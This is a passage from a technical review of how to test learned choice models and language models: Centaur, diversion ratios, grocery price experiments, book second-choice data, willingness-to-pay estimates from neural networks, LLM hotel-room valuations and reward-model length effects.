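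Other critics suspect that Centaur predicts choices from patterns in the sequence of earlier answers and makes little use of the task, as Xie and Zhu claim in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four when the instructions were removed or replaced by an order always to answer "J", and on two when it was given only the participant's past answers. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial cues, though they acknowledge that it did significantly better with the full text.

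Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, have since made a much broader test. They tuned smaller language models on the same data and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. They report the share of the model's advantage over guessing that remains:

| Information left in the prompt | Advantage retained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Instructions removed | 84% |
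| What people saw and were told also replaced by vague words such as "some points" | −12% |
| Only past choices and a minimal instruction | −26% |

Oh and Gobet found that hiding what participants saw and the feedback they received accounts for 75.7% of the total loss, so past choices alone are not enough for prediction in general. They also changed the order of earlier trials. This barely affected predictions in a task where the trials are independent, but it did affect them in a task where each question depends on the previous answer, as it should.

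This is good evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut theory, but the negative scores are a reason for some caution. A model that had only lost information could still score zero by guessing. Scores below zero mean the model made confident mistakes, probably because the altered prompts were unlike its training data, so some of the loss may reflect unfamiliar wording. Training new models on the altered prompts would show how much people's past choices alone can predict.

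A model can use the right information without processing it as people do. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like output the ascription fallacy. They tested language models without Centaur's training on the task that Binz and colleagues had used for their main brain comparison. Given a description of the task, these models could fit behaviour about as well as Centaur and show similar alignment with brain activity. If quite different models achieve the same match, the match is weak evidence for any one mechanism.

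Changing the test can also reveal differences that average accuracy hides. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that Centaur's answers to moral scenarios correlated with people's better than some other models' answers did, but did not consistently follow people's answers when the wording changed. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues report that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. Binz and colleagues had found that people take longer over choices that Centaur predicts with less certainty, and that Centaur's uncertainty predicts response times better than the cognitive models' uncertainty does.

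Accurate prediction is evidence about a model's internal features to the extent that a model with different features would have predicted worse. Eight of Oh and Gobet's models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, predicted new participants in familiar experiments about equally well. Their negative log-likelihoods were between 0.509 and 0.537, and even the smallest model matched Centaur when tuned with more adjustable parameters. On eighteen new experiments, the same eight models ranged more widely, from 0.788 to 1.033. Accurate prediction there rules out far more alternatives, so Binz and colleagues' results on new experiments are better evidence than their results on new participants. Oh and Gobet still do not regard their models as theories of cognition. They propose using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all, which gives psychologists a target for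 models that do specify a mechanism.

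## Predicting what people choose when prices or options change

A random held-out sample usually contains the same options as the training data, at similar prices, so a model can predict those choices well from how popular each option is and what each person tends to pick. If a railway cancels its fast train, predicting what that train's passengers will choose instead also requires information about which remaining options they consider most similar to it.

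### Where the passengers of a cancelled train go

When an option becomes more expensive, worse or unavailable, some of the people who would have chosen it move to other options. Economists call the way they spread over those options a substitution pattern, and they often measure it with diversion ratios. The diversion ratio from option $j$ to option $k$ is the share of $j$'s customers who choose $k$ once $j$ is gone:

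$$D_{j\to k} = \frac{P_k(\text{without } j) - P_k}{P_j}$$

Suppose the train travellers can also take a coach, which is ten euros cheaper than the slow train and takes fifteen minutes longer. With the same two classes and weights as before, they choose as follows:

| | Fast train | Slow train | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-sensitive class (60%) | 12% | 33% | 55% |
| Price-tolerant class (40%) | 55% | 33% | 12% |
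| Everyone | 29% | 33% | 38% |

A plain logit with a constant for each option can match the bottom row exactly. But when the fast train disappears, independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps the slow train and the coach at their old ratio of 33 to 38, so the plain logit sends 47% of the fast train's passengers to the slow train and 53% to the coach. In the two-class model, three quarters of those passengers are price-tolerant and most of them dislike the long coach ride, so 64% move to the slow train and 36% to the coach. The plain logit predicts new travellers' choices among all three options perfectly, but it wrongly makes the coach the closest substitute for the fast train.

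A mixed logit can avoid this because its weights vary across people. If $x_j$ contains the attributes of option $j$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the weights, the systematic utilities of $j$ and $k$ have covariance $x_j^{\top}\Sigma x_k$. Options with a high covariance appeal to the same people and are close substitutes. Mixing the factors with a matrix $R$, as in the earlier example, leaves this product unchanged, so researchers cannot use a substitution test to confirm that they have named any single factor correctly.

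### Supermarket prices as small experiments

Tests of learned user and product vectors on changed prices go back to two studies of grocery purchases. In *SHOPPER*, Ruiz, Athey and Blei (2017) modelled a customer who fills a basket one item at a time. The model learns a vector of 100 numbers for each item and another for each customer's preferences. Shorter vectors determine how sensitive each customer is to each item's price. Their data contain 570,878 baskets from 3,206 customers, and they tested the model on the last two months.

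They also scored it separately on purchases of items whose price was far from its average for the month. The average log-likelihoods were:

| Test purchases | Number | Model without prices | Model with prices | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 540,000 | −4.730 | −4.724 | 0.006 |
| Price more than 2.5% from average | 231,000 | −4.778 | −4.741 | 0.037 |
| Price more than 5% from average | 139,000 | −4.801 | −4.774 | 0.027 |
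| Price more than 15% from average | 25,000 | −4.83 | −4.64 | 0.19 |

Knowing the prices raises the typical predicted probability of the purchased item by only 0.6% across all purchases, but by 21% when prices are most unusual. On an ordinary test set, price sensitivity would have seemed to matter very little.

The subsets include a purchase only if the purchased item had an unusual price, so they leave out shoppers who saw a large discount and bought something else at its normal price. Testing on these subsets may therefore fail to penalise a model that exaggerates how strongly people respond to discounts. Ruiz and colleagues also restrict the price vectors to positive numbers, so the model cannot learn that anyone likes high prices. A price weight with the right sign is therefore not evidence for this model.

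Donnelly, Ruiz and colleagues (2019) designed a stricter test in *Counterfactual Inference for Consumer Choice Across Many Product Categories*. The store they studied changed almost all its prices on Tuesday nights. They treated each price change as a small experiment, using only Tuesday and Wednesday purchases by 2,068 households in 123 product categories. In their model, a household's price sensitivity for a product is again the inner product of two learned vectors.

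This design assumes that Tuesday and Wednesday shoppers differ in the same way every week, apart from the prices they face. To check this, Donnelly and colleagues pretended that prices had changed in weeks when they had not. These fake changes should have had no effect, but 13 of the 123 product categories failed at least one of four checks at the 1% level. Chance would produce about five failures, so the assumption probably does not hold for every category.

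They then compared models on held-out weeks in which a product's own price changed, a rival product's price changed, or a rival went into or out of stock. The best competing model was a mixed logit that received a separate estimate of each household's taste for each product. For individual households and popular products, the average log-likelihoods were:

| Held-out weeks | Learned vectors | Best competing model | Gap |
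|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.1070 | −0.1156 | 0.0086 |
| Own price changed | −0.1374 | −0.1465 | 0.0091 |
| Rival's price changed | −0.0925 | −0.1006 | 0.0081 |
| Rival's stock changed | −0.0924 | −0.1033 | 0.0109 |

The learned vectors did best in all four rows, but their lead is nearly as large over all weeks as in the weeks with a change. Most of the lead probably comes from capturing each household's tastes, which would also have helped on a random held-out sample. The lead is much less consistent when the models predict total demand instead of individual purchases. For less common products whose own price had changed, even a plain logit with demographic information did slightly better (−1.534 against −1.554).

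Other results are more informative about the vectors themselves. For each product, Donnelly and colleagues sorted households into three groups by the price response the model predicted for them. Households with higher predicted sensitivity responded more to held-out price changes. A feature labelled "price-sensitive user" needs this kind of evidence because it has to sort people by how they react to prices, not just by what they tend to buy.

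The model also learned something about which products are similar, without information about the store's finer product classes, such as Fuji and Gala within apples. When one product's price rises by 1%, the model predicts that demand rises by 0.0186% for another product in the same class and by 0.0080% for a product in a different class of the same category. The same-class increase is 132% larger. In a plain logit, where such differences can arise only from prices and popularity, it is 16% larger.

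### Second choices among ten books

*Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (Compiani, Morozov and Seiler, 2025) reports an experiment that recorded shoppers' second choices, which supermarket data do not. Each participant chose one of ten books: four mysteries, three fantasy novels and three self-help books. The page showed each book's cover, description, reviews, genre, length and year, with a random price between 3 and 7 dollars and a random position in the list. The researchers then removed the chosen book and asked the participant to choose again from the other nine. After exclusions, 9,265 participants remained.

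They estimated every model on the first choices only. Pretrained neural networks turned the covers and texts into embeddings, and principal component analysis reduced each set of embeddings to the few directions along which the ten books differ most. These components then entered a mixed logit:

$$V_{ij} = \delta_j + \alpha_i\,price_{ij} + \gamma\,rank_{ij} + \theta_i^{\top}PC_j$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the general appeal of book $j$, $rank_{ij}$ is its position on participant $i$'s page, and $PC_j$ contains the book's components. The weights $\theta_i$ vary between people around a mean of zero, so the components don't make any book more appealing on average, but they affect which books appeal to the same people. The researchers chose the components for each model with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit to the first choices and penalises extra parameters.

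They then compared predicted and observed diversion ratios for all 90 ordered pairs of books. The plain logit had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 9.1 percentage points. For each source of information, the model with the best AIC did as follows:

| Source of the attributes | Typical error (points) | Reduction from plain logit | Range over all models tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover images | 8.5 | 7.0% | 2.1% to 9.4% |
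| Titles | 8.5 | 7.3% | 4.3% to 7.9% |
| Listed attributes (length and year) | 8.1 | 11.7% | −0.3% to 14.1% |
| Descriptions | 7.6 | 17.0% | 6.5% to 18.1% |
| Reviews | 7.0 | 23.0% | 9.8% to 23.0% |

First choices barely distinguish these models. The review model typically gives the book a participant chose first a probability only about 0.2% higher than the plain logit does, but its error on second choices is 23% lower. Among the models with components, those with a better AIC on first choices tended to have smaller errors on second choices (correlation 0.78). Adding listed attributes or image components to the review model did not improve it, which suggests that reviews, attributes and images largely contain the same information.

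Even the review model underestimates how strongly people stay with similar books:

| First choice and a similar book | Observed | Plain logit | Listed attributes | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dopamine Detox* to *Don't Believe Everything You Think* (self-help) | 35.3% | 14.3% | 22.0% | 26.6% |
| *Please Tell Me* to *The Inmate* (mystery) | 32.5% | 15.3% | 16.2% | 17.3% |
| *The Ashes & The Star-Cursed King* to *The Serpent & The Wings of Night* (fantasy) | 27.5% | 8.2% | 12.3% | 10.4% |

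The fantasy novels in the last row belong to the same series, and the review components place them close together. But the review model predicts that more of the first book's readers would switch to each of three mysteries than to the other fantasy novel. The fitted model makes too little use of the similarity in the vectors. Compiani and colleagues attribute failures like this to insufficient variation in the first choices.

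Participants did not pay for or receive the books, though their choices agreed with the genres they had named as favourites. The selection of books may also have slightly favoured the embeddings. From sets with a balanced mix of genres, the researchers picked the ten books whose image and text embeddings differed most, but they did not select for differences in length or year.

Compiani and colleagues treat embeddings as correlated with whatever people care about, without assuming that anyone looks at a book's cover. They say such a model can predict responses to new prices, mergers or missing products as long as the embeddings would stay the same. It is less suitable if a publisher redesigns a book, because a new cover changes the embedding and the model does not show how that affects demand. Even a price change can shift review embeddings, since reviewers write things like "overpriced".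 For a product not yet on sale, the researcher has to build the embedding from material that exists before the launch.

They also fitted the models to Amazon purchases in 40 product categories, and the embeddings improved the AIC in all of them. The average predicted diversion to a product's closest substitute rose from 22% in the plain logit to 47% with the embeddings. There was no second-choice data to check these predictions against, so it is unclear which model is right.

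### When the embedding is a poor proxy

Christensen and Compiani (2026), in *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals*, studied what happens when embeddings capture the true attributes only roughly. They simulated 10,000 consumers choosing among ten products and added increasing noise to the attributes given to a mixed logit model. With more noise, the estimated spread of people's weights shrank towards zero, and the predictions ended up matching those of a plain logit, the model that mixed logit was meant to improve on.

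One proposed correction compares people's first choices with the probabilities the model assigned to those choices, and uses the discrepancies to adjust the predicted diversion. On the book data, it raised the share of books for which the model correctly identified the closest substitute from 40% to 70%.

When researchers use second choices to judge an embedding, predictions that resemble a plain logit's do not prove that people see the options as unrelated, because a noisy embedding has the same effect. The correction takes information from the choices themselves, so the uncorrected result is better evidence of what the embedding contains.

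### When the options themselves change preferences

In all the models so far, removing one option leaves each person's utility for the others as it was. Psychologists have found cases where it seems to change, which they call context effects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, list three:

- Decoy effect: adding an option that is clearly worse than another makes the better one more attractive.
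- Compromise effect: adding extreme options makes the one in between more attractive.
- Similarity effect: adding an option makes similar ones less attractive.

They write the utility of option $j$ in a set $S$ as a sum,

$$u_j(S) = v_j(\varnothing) + \sum_{k} v_j(\{k\}) + \sum_{k<l} v_j(\{k,l\}) + \dots$$

where $k$ and $l$ are other options in the set. The first term is the utility of $j$ by itself, the next terms are the effects of single other options, and then come the effects of pairs and larger groups. Choice data do not identify these terms separately, but they do identify how the log odds between two options change when a third joins them.

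DeepHalo is a neural network that adds these effects in stages. Each layer averages information over all available options and uses the average to adjust each option's representation. In the basic version, a two-layer network can represent the effects of single options and pairs but nothing more complicated.

One of the paper's examples uses invented market shares for soft drinks. When only Coke and 7-Up are available, each gets 50%. When Pepsi is added, it gets 49%, Coke falls to 1% and 7-Up stays at 50%. The log odds of Coke against 7-Up fall from 0 to −3.9, which DeepHalo represents as Pepsi lowering the utility of Coke.

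Fixed preferences explain the same numbers equally well. Suppose half the population always takes a cola if there is one, and the other half always takes a non-cola if there is one. Everyone picks Pepsi over Coke 98% of the time, and 7-Up over Sprite 90% of the time. This population produces the example's shares for all eleven possible sets of drinks, even though nobody's tastes depend on what is on offer. A latent class logit with two classes can approximate these shares as closely as desired. An apparent context effect in pooled data may therefore be preference heterogeneity.

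The decoy effect can provide firmer evidence. In a random utility model with fixed preferences, adding an option cannot raise the share of an existing one, because anyone who would choose the fast train from the larger set would also choose it from the smaller set. Suppose 41% of travellers choose the fast train over the slow one. The railway then adds a third train that costs as much as the fast one but takes longer, and the fast train's share rises to 50%, which no mixture of fixed tastes could produce. Following individuals over repeated choices would also help with the soft drinks, since in the two-group population the same people would choose colas every time.

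On real data, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared DeepHalo with other models, including RUMnet, a neural network designed to represent random utility models. The test losses, where lower is better, were:

| Data | Plain logit | RUMnet | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| London travel choices | 0.864 | 0.683 | 0.643 |
| Expedia hotel bookings | 2.624 | 2.578 | 2.526 |

DeepHalo's typical predicted probability for the chosen option is about 4% higher than RUMnet's on the London data and 5% higher on the Expedia data. This suggests that choices depend on more than fixed preferences, although differences in network design could account for part of the gain. Both models were tested on ordinary held-out choices, so the results do not show how well DeepHalo would predict choices after an option was removed.

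Another experiment with DeepHalo shows how interpreting only part of a trained network can mislead. On shopping trips around San Francisco, a DeepHalo limited to the effects of single options and pairs fitted almost as well as an unlimited one, with losses of 1.534 and 1.533. An ordinary network of similar size also reached 1.534, but removing everything above pairs after training raised its loss to 1.607. Simple effects were enough to describe the choices, but the ordinary network had learned its simple and complicated effects together, so its simple part did not describe the choices well on its own.

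### Running the test on a recommender or a reward model

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) comes closest in this line of work to a second-choice test of a recommender. It models Netflix viewing using data from two million US users and about 7,000 titles. The model learns a vector for each title, computes each user's vector from their viewing history, and adds a bonus for titles that Netflix recommends to that user.

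To validate the model, Netflix ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users. In each group, it showed one category of titles, such as films or unscripted shows, more often and others less often. The researchers measured where the viewing of the less visible titles went and compared this diversion with the model's predictions, made from a control group. Predicted and observed diversion had a correlation of 0.86.

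The result is encouraging, but the title vectors may not explain all of it. People watch a title more when Netflix shows it more, regardless of which other titles it resembles, and the bonuses in the model can capture that effect. The researchers also built this model to study demand, and it is not the system that chooses Netflix's recommendations.

The same test could use a production recommender's own vectors, provided that its training objective has the logit form, so that its scores translate into choice probabilities $P_{nj}$. The predicted diversion from item $j$ to item $k$ is then

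$$D_{j\to k} = \frac{\sum_n P_{nj}\,\dfrac{P_{nk}}{1-P_{nj}}}{\sum_n P_{nj}}$$

For each user, the fraction $P_{nk}/(1-P_{nj})$ is the plain logit's proportional split. The sum gives more weight to users who were likely to choose $j$, which lets items similar to $j$ gain more. With the two classes of travellers in place of the users, the formula gives the 64% found earlier. Engineers could measure actual diversion by briefly hiding random items, or by asking users what they would choose instead. The baseline is a plain logit fitted to the items' overall popularity, and a recommender whose user vectors describe real differences in taste should beat it.

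A standard reward model would fail such a test if people's tastes differ. It gives each response a single score, so, like the plain logit, it predicts that when an option is removed, the people who chose it will divide among the remaining options in proportion to those options' popularity. Suppose a user asks whether to leave her job, and two cautious answers and one encouraging answer are equally popular. If one cautious answer is removed, the model predicts that the people who preferred it will split evenly between the remaining two, even if nearly all of them would pick the other cautious answer.

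The test becomes informative for reward models with separate weights for each annotator, like the one Eldagla and colleagues examined. Annotators could choose the best of four responses, then choose again from the other three after their first choice is removed. None of the studies described here has done this with a reward model. Compiani and colleagues had thousands of people choosing among the same ten books, but a typical preference dataset has only a few votes on each prompt, so researchers could pool prompts by feature. For example, they could check whether annotators who picked the most concise response move to the next most concise one more often than its general popularity would suggest.

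## Willingness to pay and consistent trade-offs

Willingness to pay measures how much money a faster journey or a better hotel room is worth according to a model. Diversion ratios don't show this, only which options the model treats as close substitutes. Willingness to pay is a good test of a learned model because a model can predict choices well and still get these values badly wrong.

The test has four parts:

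- Sign: a higher price should make an option less attractive, and an improvement should have a positive value.
- Size: the amounts should be believable beside people's wages or the prices on offer.
- Stability: they should barely change when someone reorders the options, rewords a description without altering its content, or retrains the model on the same data.
- Agreement: they should be close to estimates from people who faced similar choices.

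Agreement is the hardest part to judge because human estimates also depend on the method. The two mixed logits, for example, gave very different values of time for the same travel choices.

### Trade-offs from a network's derivatives

A neural network has no single price weight, because its utility can respond to price differently at each fare and for each person. But a researcher can measure the slope at any given point. She raises the fare very slightly, keeps everything else fixed, and records how much the utility changes. She does the same for another attribute $a$ and divides:

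$$WTP_a = -\frac{\partial V/\partial a}{\partial V/\partial price}$$

In a linear logit the derivatives are the weights, so this gives the familiar ratio.

Suppose a network has learned the utility $V = -4\ln(fare) - 0.1\,time$ for train trips, with fares in euros and time in minutes. The slope with respect to the fare is $-4/fare$, which is −0.2 at a fare of 20 euros and −0.1 at 40 euros. Dividing the time slope of −0.1 by the fare slope gives the value of a saved minute, which is 0.5 euros at the lower fare and 1 euro at the higher one. These values hold only for small changes. At 20 euros, multiplying the value of one minute by ten gives 5 euros, but the fare rise that exactly offsets ten saved minutes is about 5.68 euros, because each additional euro lowers utility slightly less than the one before.

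Researchers can also use the slopes of the choice probabilities. If the fare of train $i$ affects only that train's utility, the slope of its probability is $P_i(1-P_i)$ times the slope of its utility, and this factor cancels in the ratio. Some networks let one train's fare affect the utilities of all the trains. Probabilities are safer for these networks, because adding the same function of the fares to every utility would change the slopes of the utilities but not the predicted choices.

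The trade-off ratios at a single point always agree with each other. If a minute is worth 0.5 euros and avoiding a change of trains is worth five minutes, then avoiding the change is worth 2.5 euros. A researcher can therefore find inconsistency only by comparing different points, wordings or training runs.

Errors in the price slope matter most when the slope is close to zero, as with the price weight in a logit. A slope of −0.01 instead of −0.2 raises the value of a minute from 0.5 to 10 euros, and a slope of +0.01 makes it −10 euros.

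### Similar predictions, different values of time

Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, calculated such ratios from 8,418 choices in a Singapore survey between walking, public transport, ride sharing, an autonomous vehicle and driving. They tried 100 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers and the strength of the penalties. They then trained the most accurate design, which had five hidden layers, another 100 times on the same data.

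These networks were 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a plain logit. They agreed closely on market shares and very poorly on how people respond to costs and travel times:

| Quantity | Mean of 100 runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people driving (actual share 44.5%) | 46.9% | 1.8 points |
| Change in driving when its cost rises by 1% | −1.9% | 5.0 points |
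| Change in walking when it takes 1% longer | −5.3% | 6.9 points |

Three of the runs had similar accuracies (60.2%, 59.5% and 58.6%) but very different curves for the effect of driving cost. In one, the predicted chance of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rose from $7 to $9. In another, it increased as the cost rose above $25, a range with few observations. Some hyperparameter settings produced a flat curve, which has a cost slope of zero and so gives no value of time.

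The values of time varied widely between runs, and some were negative. In one run, the median was about $27 an hour, but a sizeable share of individuals had negative values. Wang and colleagues consider the median reasonable because it lies between $5.7 and $70, a range they derived from earlier studies and the average US wage, but that range is so wide that almost any positive value would fall within it.

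Averages over many runs or many people were more sensible, and Wang and colleagues recommend them. These averages are useful to an economist who wants to learn about travellers, but less helpful to someone studying a particular recommender, because a company deploys one trained network, and its price slope may be very different from the average of 100 networks.

### Building the trade-off into the model

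One response is to use a network for only part of the model. Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, introduced TasteNet-MNL, in which a network takes in a person's characteristics, such as income, and outputs that person's weights. An ordinary logit then applies those weights to the attributes. In their applications they fix the cost weight at −1, so the weight on time is minus the value of a minute. A final transformation prevents the time weight from being positive.

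Han and colleagues tested the design on simulated data in which they made each person's value of time depend on income, full-time work, flexible hours and the interactions between them. TasteNet-MNL recovered these values with an average error of 0.3%, while logit models that left out some interactions were off by about 10%.

They also published the weights of the network's seven hidden units, so we can check one case by hand. For a full-time worker with fixed hours who earns $30 an hour, the planted value of a minute is $0.55, and the network gives $0.549. For such workers, each additional dollar of income per minute should add $0.70 to the value of a minute. The network adds $0.703, split across four hidden units that contribute 0.289, 0.197, 0.158 and 0.060. The largest contributes only 41% of the total, so a researcher who labelled it "effect of income" would have missed more than half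 of the effect.

On real data from 1,192 Swiss travellers, TasteNet-MNL predicted 70.3% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 67.8% for the best logit. It valued an hour on the train at about 140 francs, while that logit gave 111. Han and colleagues trust the higher figure because the model predicts better, but this is a weak reason given how little accuracy constrained the trade-offs in Singapore. The size of the estimate is also questionable, because *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (Villarraga and Daziano, 2025) reports that an earlier Swiss study found an average of 17.1 francs an hour. Most of that gap probably comes from the surveys and the trips they covered, since even the simplest logit gives 80 francs on Han and colleagues' data. The estimate's sign is not evidence either way, because the model's design guarantees it, as SHOPPER's design did for its price vectors.

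Villarraga and Daziano guide the model towards sensible trade-offs without forcing their sign. Their utility is the sum of an ordinary linear part and two neural networks, each multiplied by a scale factor. A penalty can shrink these factors, so the model falls back on the linear part when the data don't support anything more complicated. They train the linear part first and then let the networks learn. From that point they add random noise to each training step and save versions of the model, which together approximate the range of models consistent with the data. Each version gives a trade-off, and the middle 95% of these form an interval.

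They simulated 100 datasets with known trade-offs and counted how often the intervals contained the true average:

| Model | True value in interval, 1,000 people | Accuracy | True value in interval, 10,000 people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear part plus networks | 97.0% | 71.0% | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 80.8% | 70.0% | 93.0% | 78.0% |
| Logit | 74.5% | 72.5% | 62.3% | 72.9% |

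With 1,000 people, the logit predicts best but has the least reliable trade-offs. Its intervals get worse with more data because they narrow around values that are wrong wherever the true utility is curved.

The same thing happened with 3,277 real commuting trips in New York. An ordinary network was slightly more accurate than the structured model (78.7% against 78.2%), but it gave many people negative values of time, some as extreme as −$1,000 an hour, and its median value was also negative. Choosing by accuracy would have meant picking the model that fails the sign test. The structured model gave positive average values throughout the sample. However, these values partly reflect the engineers' settings, because the strength of the model's penalty changed both their size and whether an hour in a car was worth more than an hour on public transport.

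### Language models choosing hotel rooms

A language model receives a price as text, so researchers have no convenient price variable to differentiate with respect to. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) instead treated three language models as survey respondents. They told each model that a user relied on it to make all decisions, described two hotel rooms, and required it to answer A or B.

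The rooms differed in seven attributes: view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, a guest smartphone, cancellation terms, and a price between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. These attributes combine into 480 different rooms, each of which appeared once in the 240 pairs. Reusens and colleagues fitted a logit to each model's 240 answers, then swapped the order of the rooms in every pair and repeated the procedure.

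They measured each attribute in standard deviations, so the ratio of weights has to be converted back into money. The standard deviation is 565.7 for the price and 0.5 for club access, which a room either has or lacks. GPT-4o's weights were 3.72 on club access and −3.12 on price, so its value for club access is

$$\frac{3.72}{3.12}\times\frac{565.7}{0.5}\approx 1{,}349$$

Hong Kong dollars. In a 2015 study of a Hong Kong hotel by Masiero and colleagues, which supplied the attributes, people valued it at 437. The full results are below, with the original order first and the swapped order second:

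| Attribute (HK$) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
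| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

Every value has the right sign, but many are far from the human ones. People valued the view most, while all three models valued club access most. The models also valued free cancellation at three to thirteen times the human figure. Reusens and colleagues use the human values only as a reference, since the prompt includes nothing to indicate that the user resembles that hotel's guests.

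Swapping the order tripled GPT-4o's value for the view and cut Llama's by more than half. Gemini's values were steadier. The logit's constant for the second room can be converted into money in the same way. For Llama, being listed first was worth HK$957 in the original order and HK$662 in the swapped one, both more than people would pay for the club. For Gemini, it was worth HK$103 and HK$153.

Reusens and colleagues also reworded the descriptions in three ways without changing the facts. Gemini's values again moved least and Llama's most, with some turning negative. When the researchers deleted the explanation that the club offers breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's value for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. A longer description of the view, which mentioned sunsets and the boats of famous people, nearly doubled Gemini's average value for it and more than quadrupled the other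 two models' averages. Part of the change in both cases may be reasonable, because deleting or adding details changed what a reader knows about the room. The three rewordings are therefore better evidence of instability.

Information about the user had much larger effects, as the values for club access show:

| What the prompt says about the user | Llama | GPT-4o | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
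| Nothing | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Student travelling as cheaply as possible | −190 | 160 | No estimate | 411 (leisure) |
| The same, with three cheap past choices | 181 | 243 | No estimate | 411 (leisure) |
| Business traveller whose company pays | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 | 513 (business) |

For the student, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so no finite price weight fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. For the business traveller, the very large values show only that price had almost no effect. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so we cannot tell from the data whether the value is 12,730 or 92,562. Ignoring the price may be right when an employer pays for everything.

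A good assistant should adjust its trade-offs to the user, as posterior prediction does. But business travellers' willingness to pay is only about 25% higher than leisure travellers', while the models' willingness to pay moved from near zero to many times the price of the room. When Reusens and colleagues gave Gemini the business description along with three expensive past choices, its price weight became positive, so it favoured rooms for being expensive, which no reading of the user's wishes supports.

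Four smaller models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Haiku) did so badly that Reusens and colleagues left them out of the main results. Across the experiments, the logits explained little of these models' answers, the models tended to pick the first room whatever it offered, and some price weights were positive. Dividing by a positive price weight reverses the sign of every valuation, so a desirable attribute appears to have a negative value. The three models in the tables had therefore passed an initial screening.

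### Predicting the choices of measured people

The hotel study shows how language models choose on behalf of a user, but testing whether they can reproduce the trade-offs of particular people requires a record of what those people chose.

Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, used a survey of 561 people in the UK about home heating. Each person answered three sets of six questions, choosing each time between three options whose attributes included costs. The researchers asked language models to predict individual answers from the person's other responses. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 77% accuracy, compared with 33% for random guessing. A person's earlier choices were the most useful information. The models could not have memorised the answers, because the data were unpublished.

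A model with 77% accuracy can still imply poor trade-offs, as the New York networks showed. A direct test would fit one logit to people's answers and another to the model's predictions of those answers, then compare the two sets of valuations. Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar report that Brand, Israeli and Ngwe made a similar comparison for consumer products. Brand and colleagues found that valuations derived from language models' answers were close to people's, and they used earlier survey data to bring them closer.

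Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, got a less encouraging result using a survey of 1,971 US adults about COVID-19 vaccines. They asked several GPT models to choose as a random person would, and added growing numbers of these answers to 50 real ones. The error in the estimated weights did not shrink as they added GPT answers, and with most models it grew. Adding human answers instead brought the error towards zero. The models' errors are therefore systematic and do not average out.

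The size of the error is harder to interpret because it is calculated from raw weights, which also depend on how consistently GPT and people choose. The vaccines had no price, but ratios of these weights would still measure other trade-offs, such as how much extra protection makes up for a higher risk of side effects. Some wrong trade-offs may also come from misreading. In one conversation that Wang, Zhang and Zhang print, GPT judged a vaccine with side effects in 1 in 10 people better than one with side effects in 1 in 30.

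### What could replace price in a reward model

A reward model trained on data without prices needs another unit for measuring trade-offs. A good unit can be counted, varies independently of the other attributes, and is something people want less of. Length is the obvious candidate, because longer answers take more time to read. If citing a source raises an answer's score by 0.6 and each additional 100 words lowers it by 0.2, then citing the source is worth 300 extra words.

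Economic theory predicts that people prefer to pay less, but not whether they prefer shorter answers, so it does not settle the sign of the length effect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words), and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). If length did not matter, a reward model would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was short or wordy.

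All five models responded to length, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance on answers of normal length, but it usually preferred long correct answers to incorrect ones. Several newer models penalised long answers, sometimes enough to prefer a short incorrect answer. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this can overcorrect. Willingness to pay for a source, measured in words, would therefore be positive in some reward models and negative in others, even if all of them scored sources alike. A negative value would not be a sign of incoherence here, although it is when the unit is money.

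The exchange rate can also change sign within one model. Suppose length contributes $0.4L - 0.1L^2$ to the score, where $L$ is the length in hundreds of words. At 300 words, added length lowers the score at a rate of 0.2 per 100 words, and the source is worth 300 words. At 100 words, added length raises the score at the same rate, and the source is worth minus 300 words.

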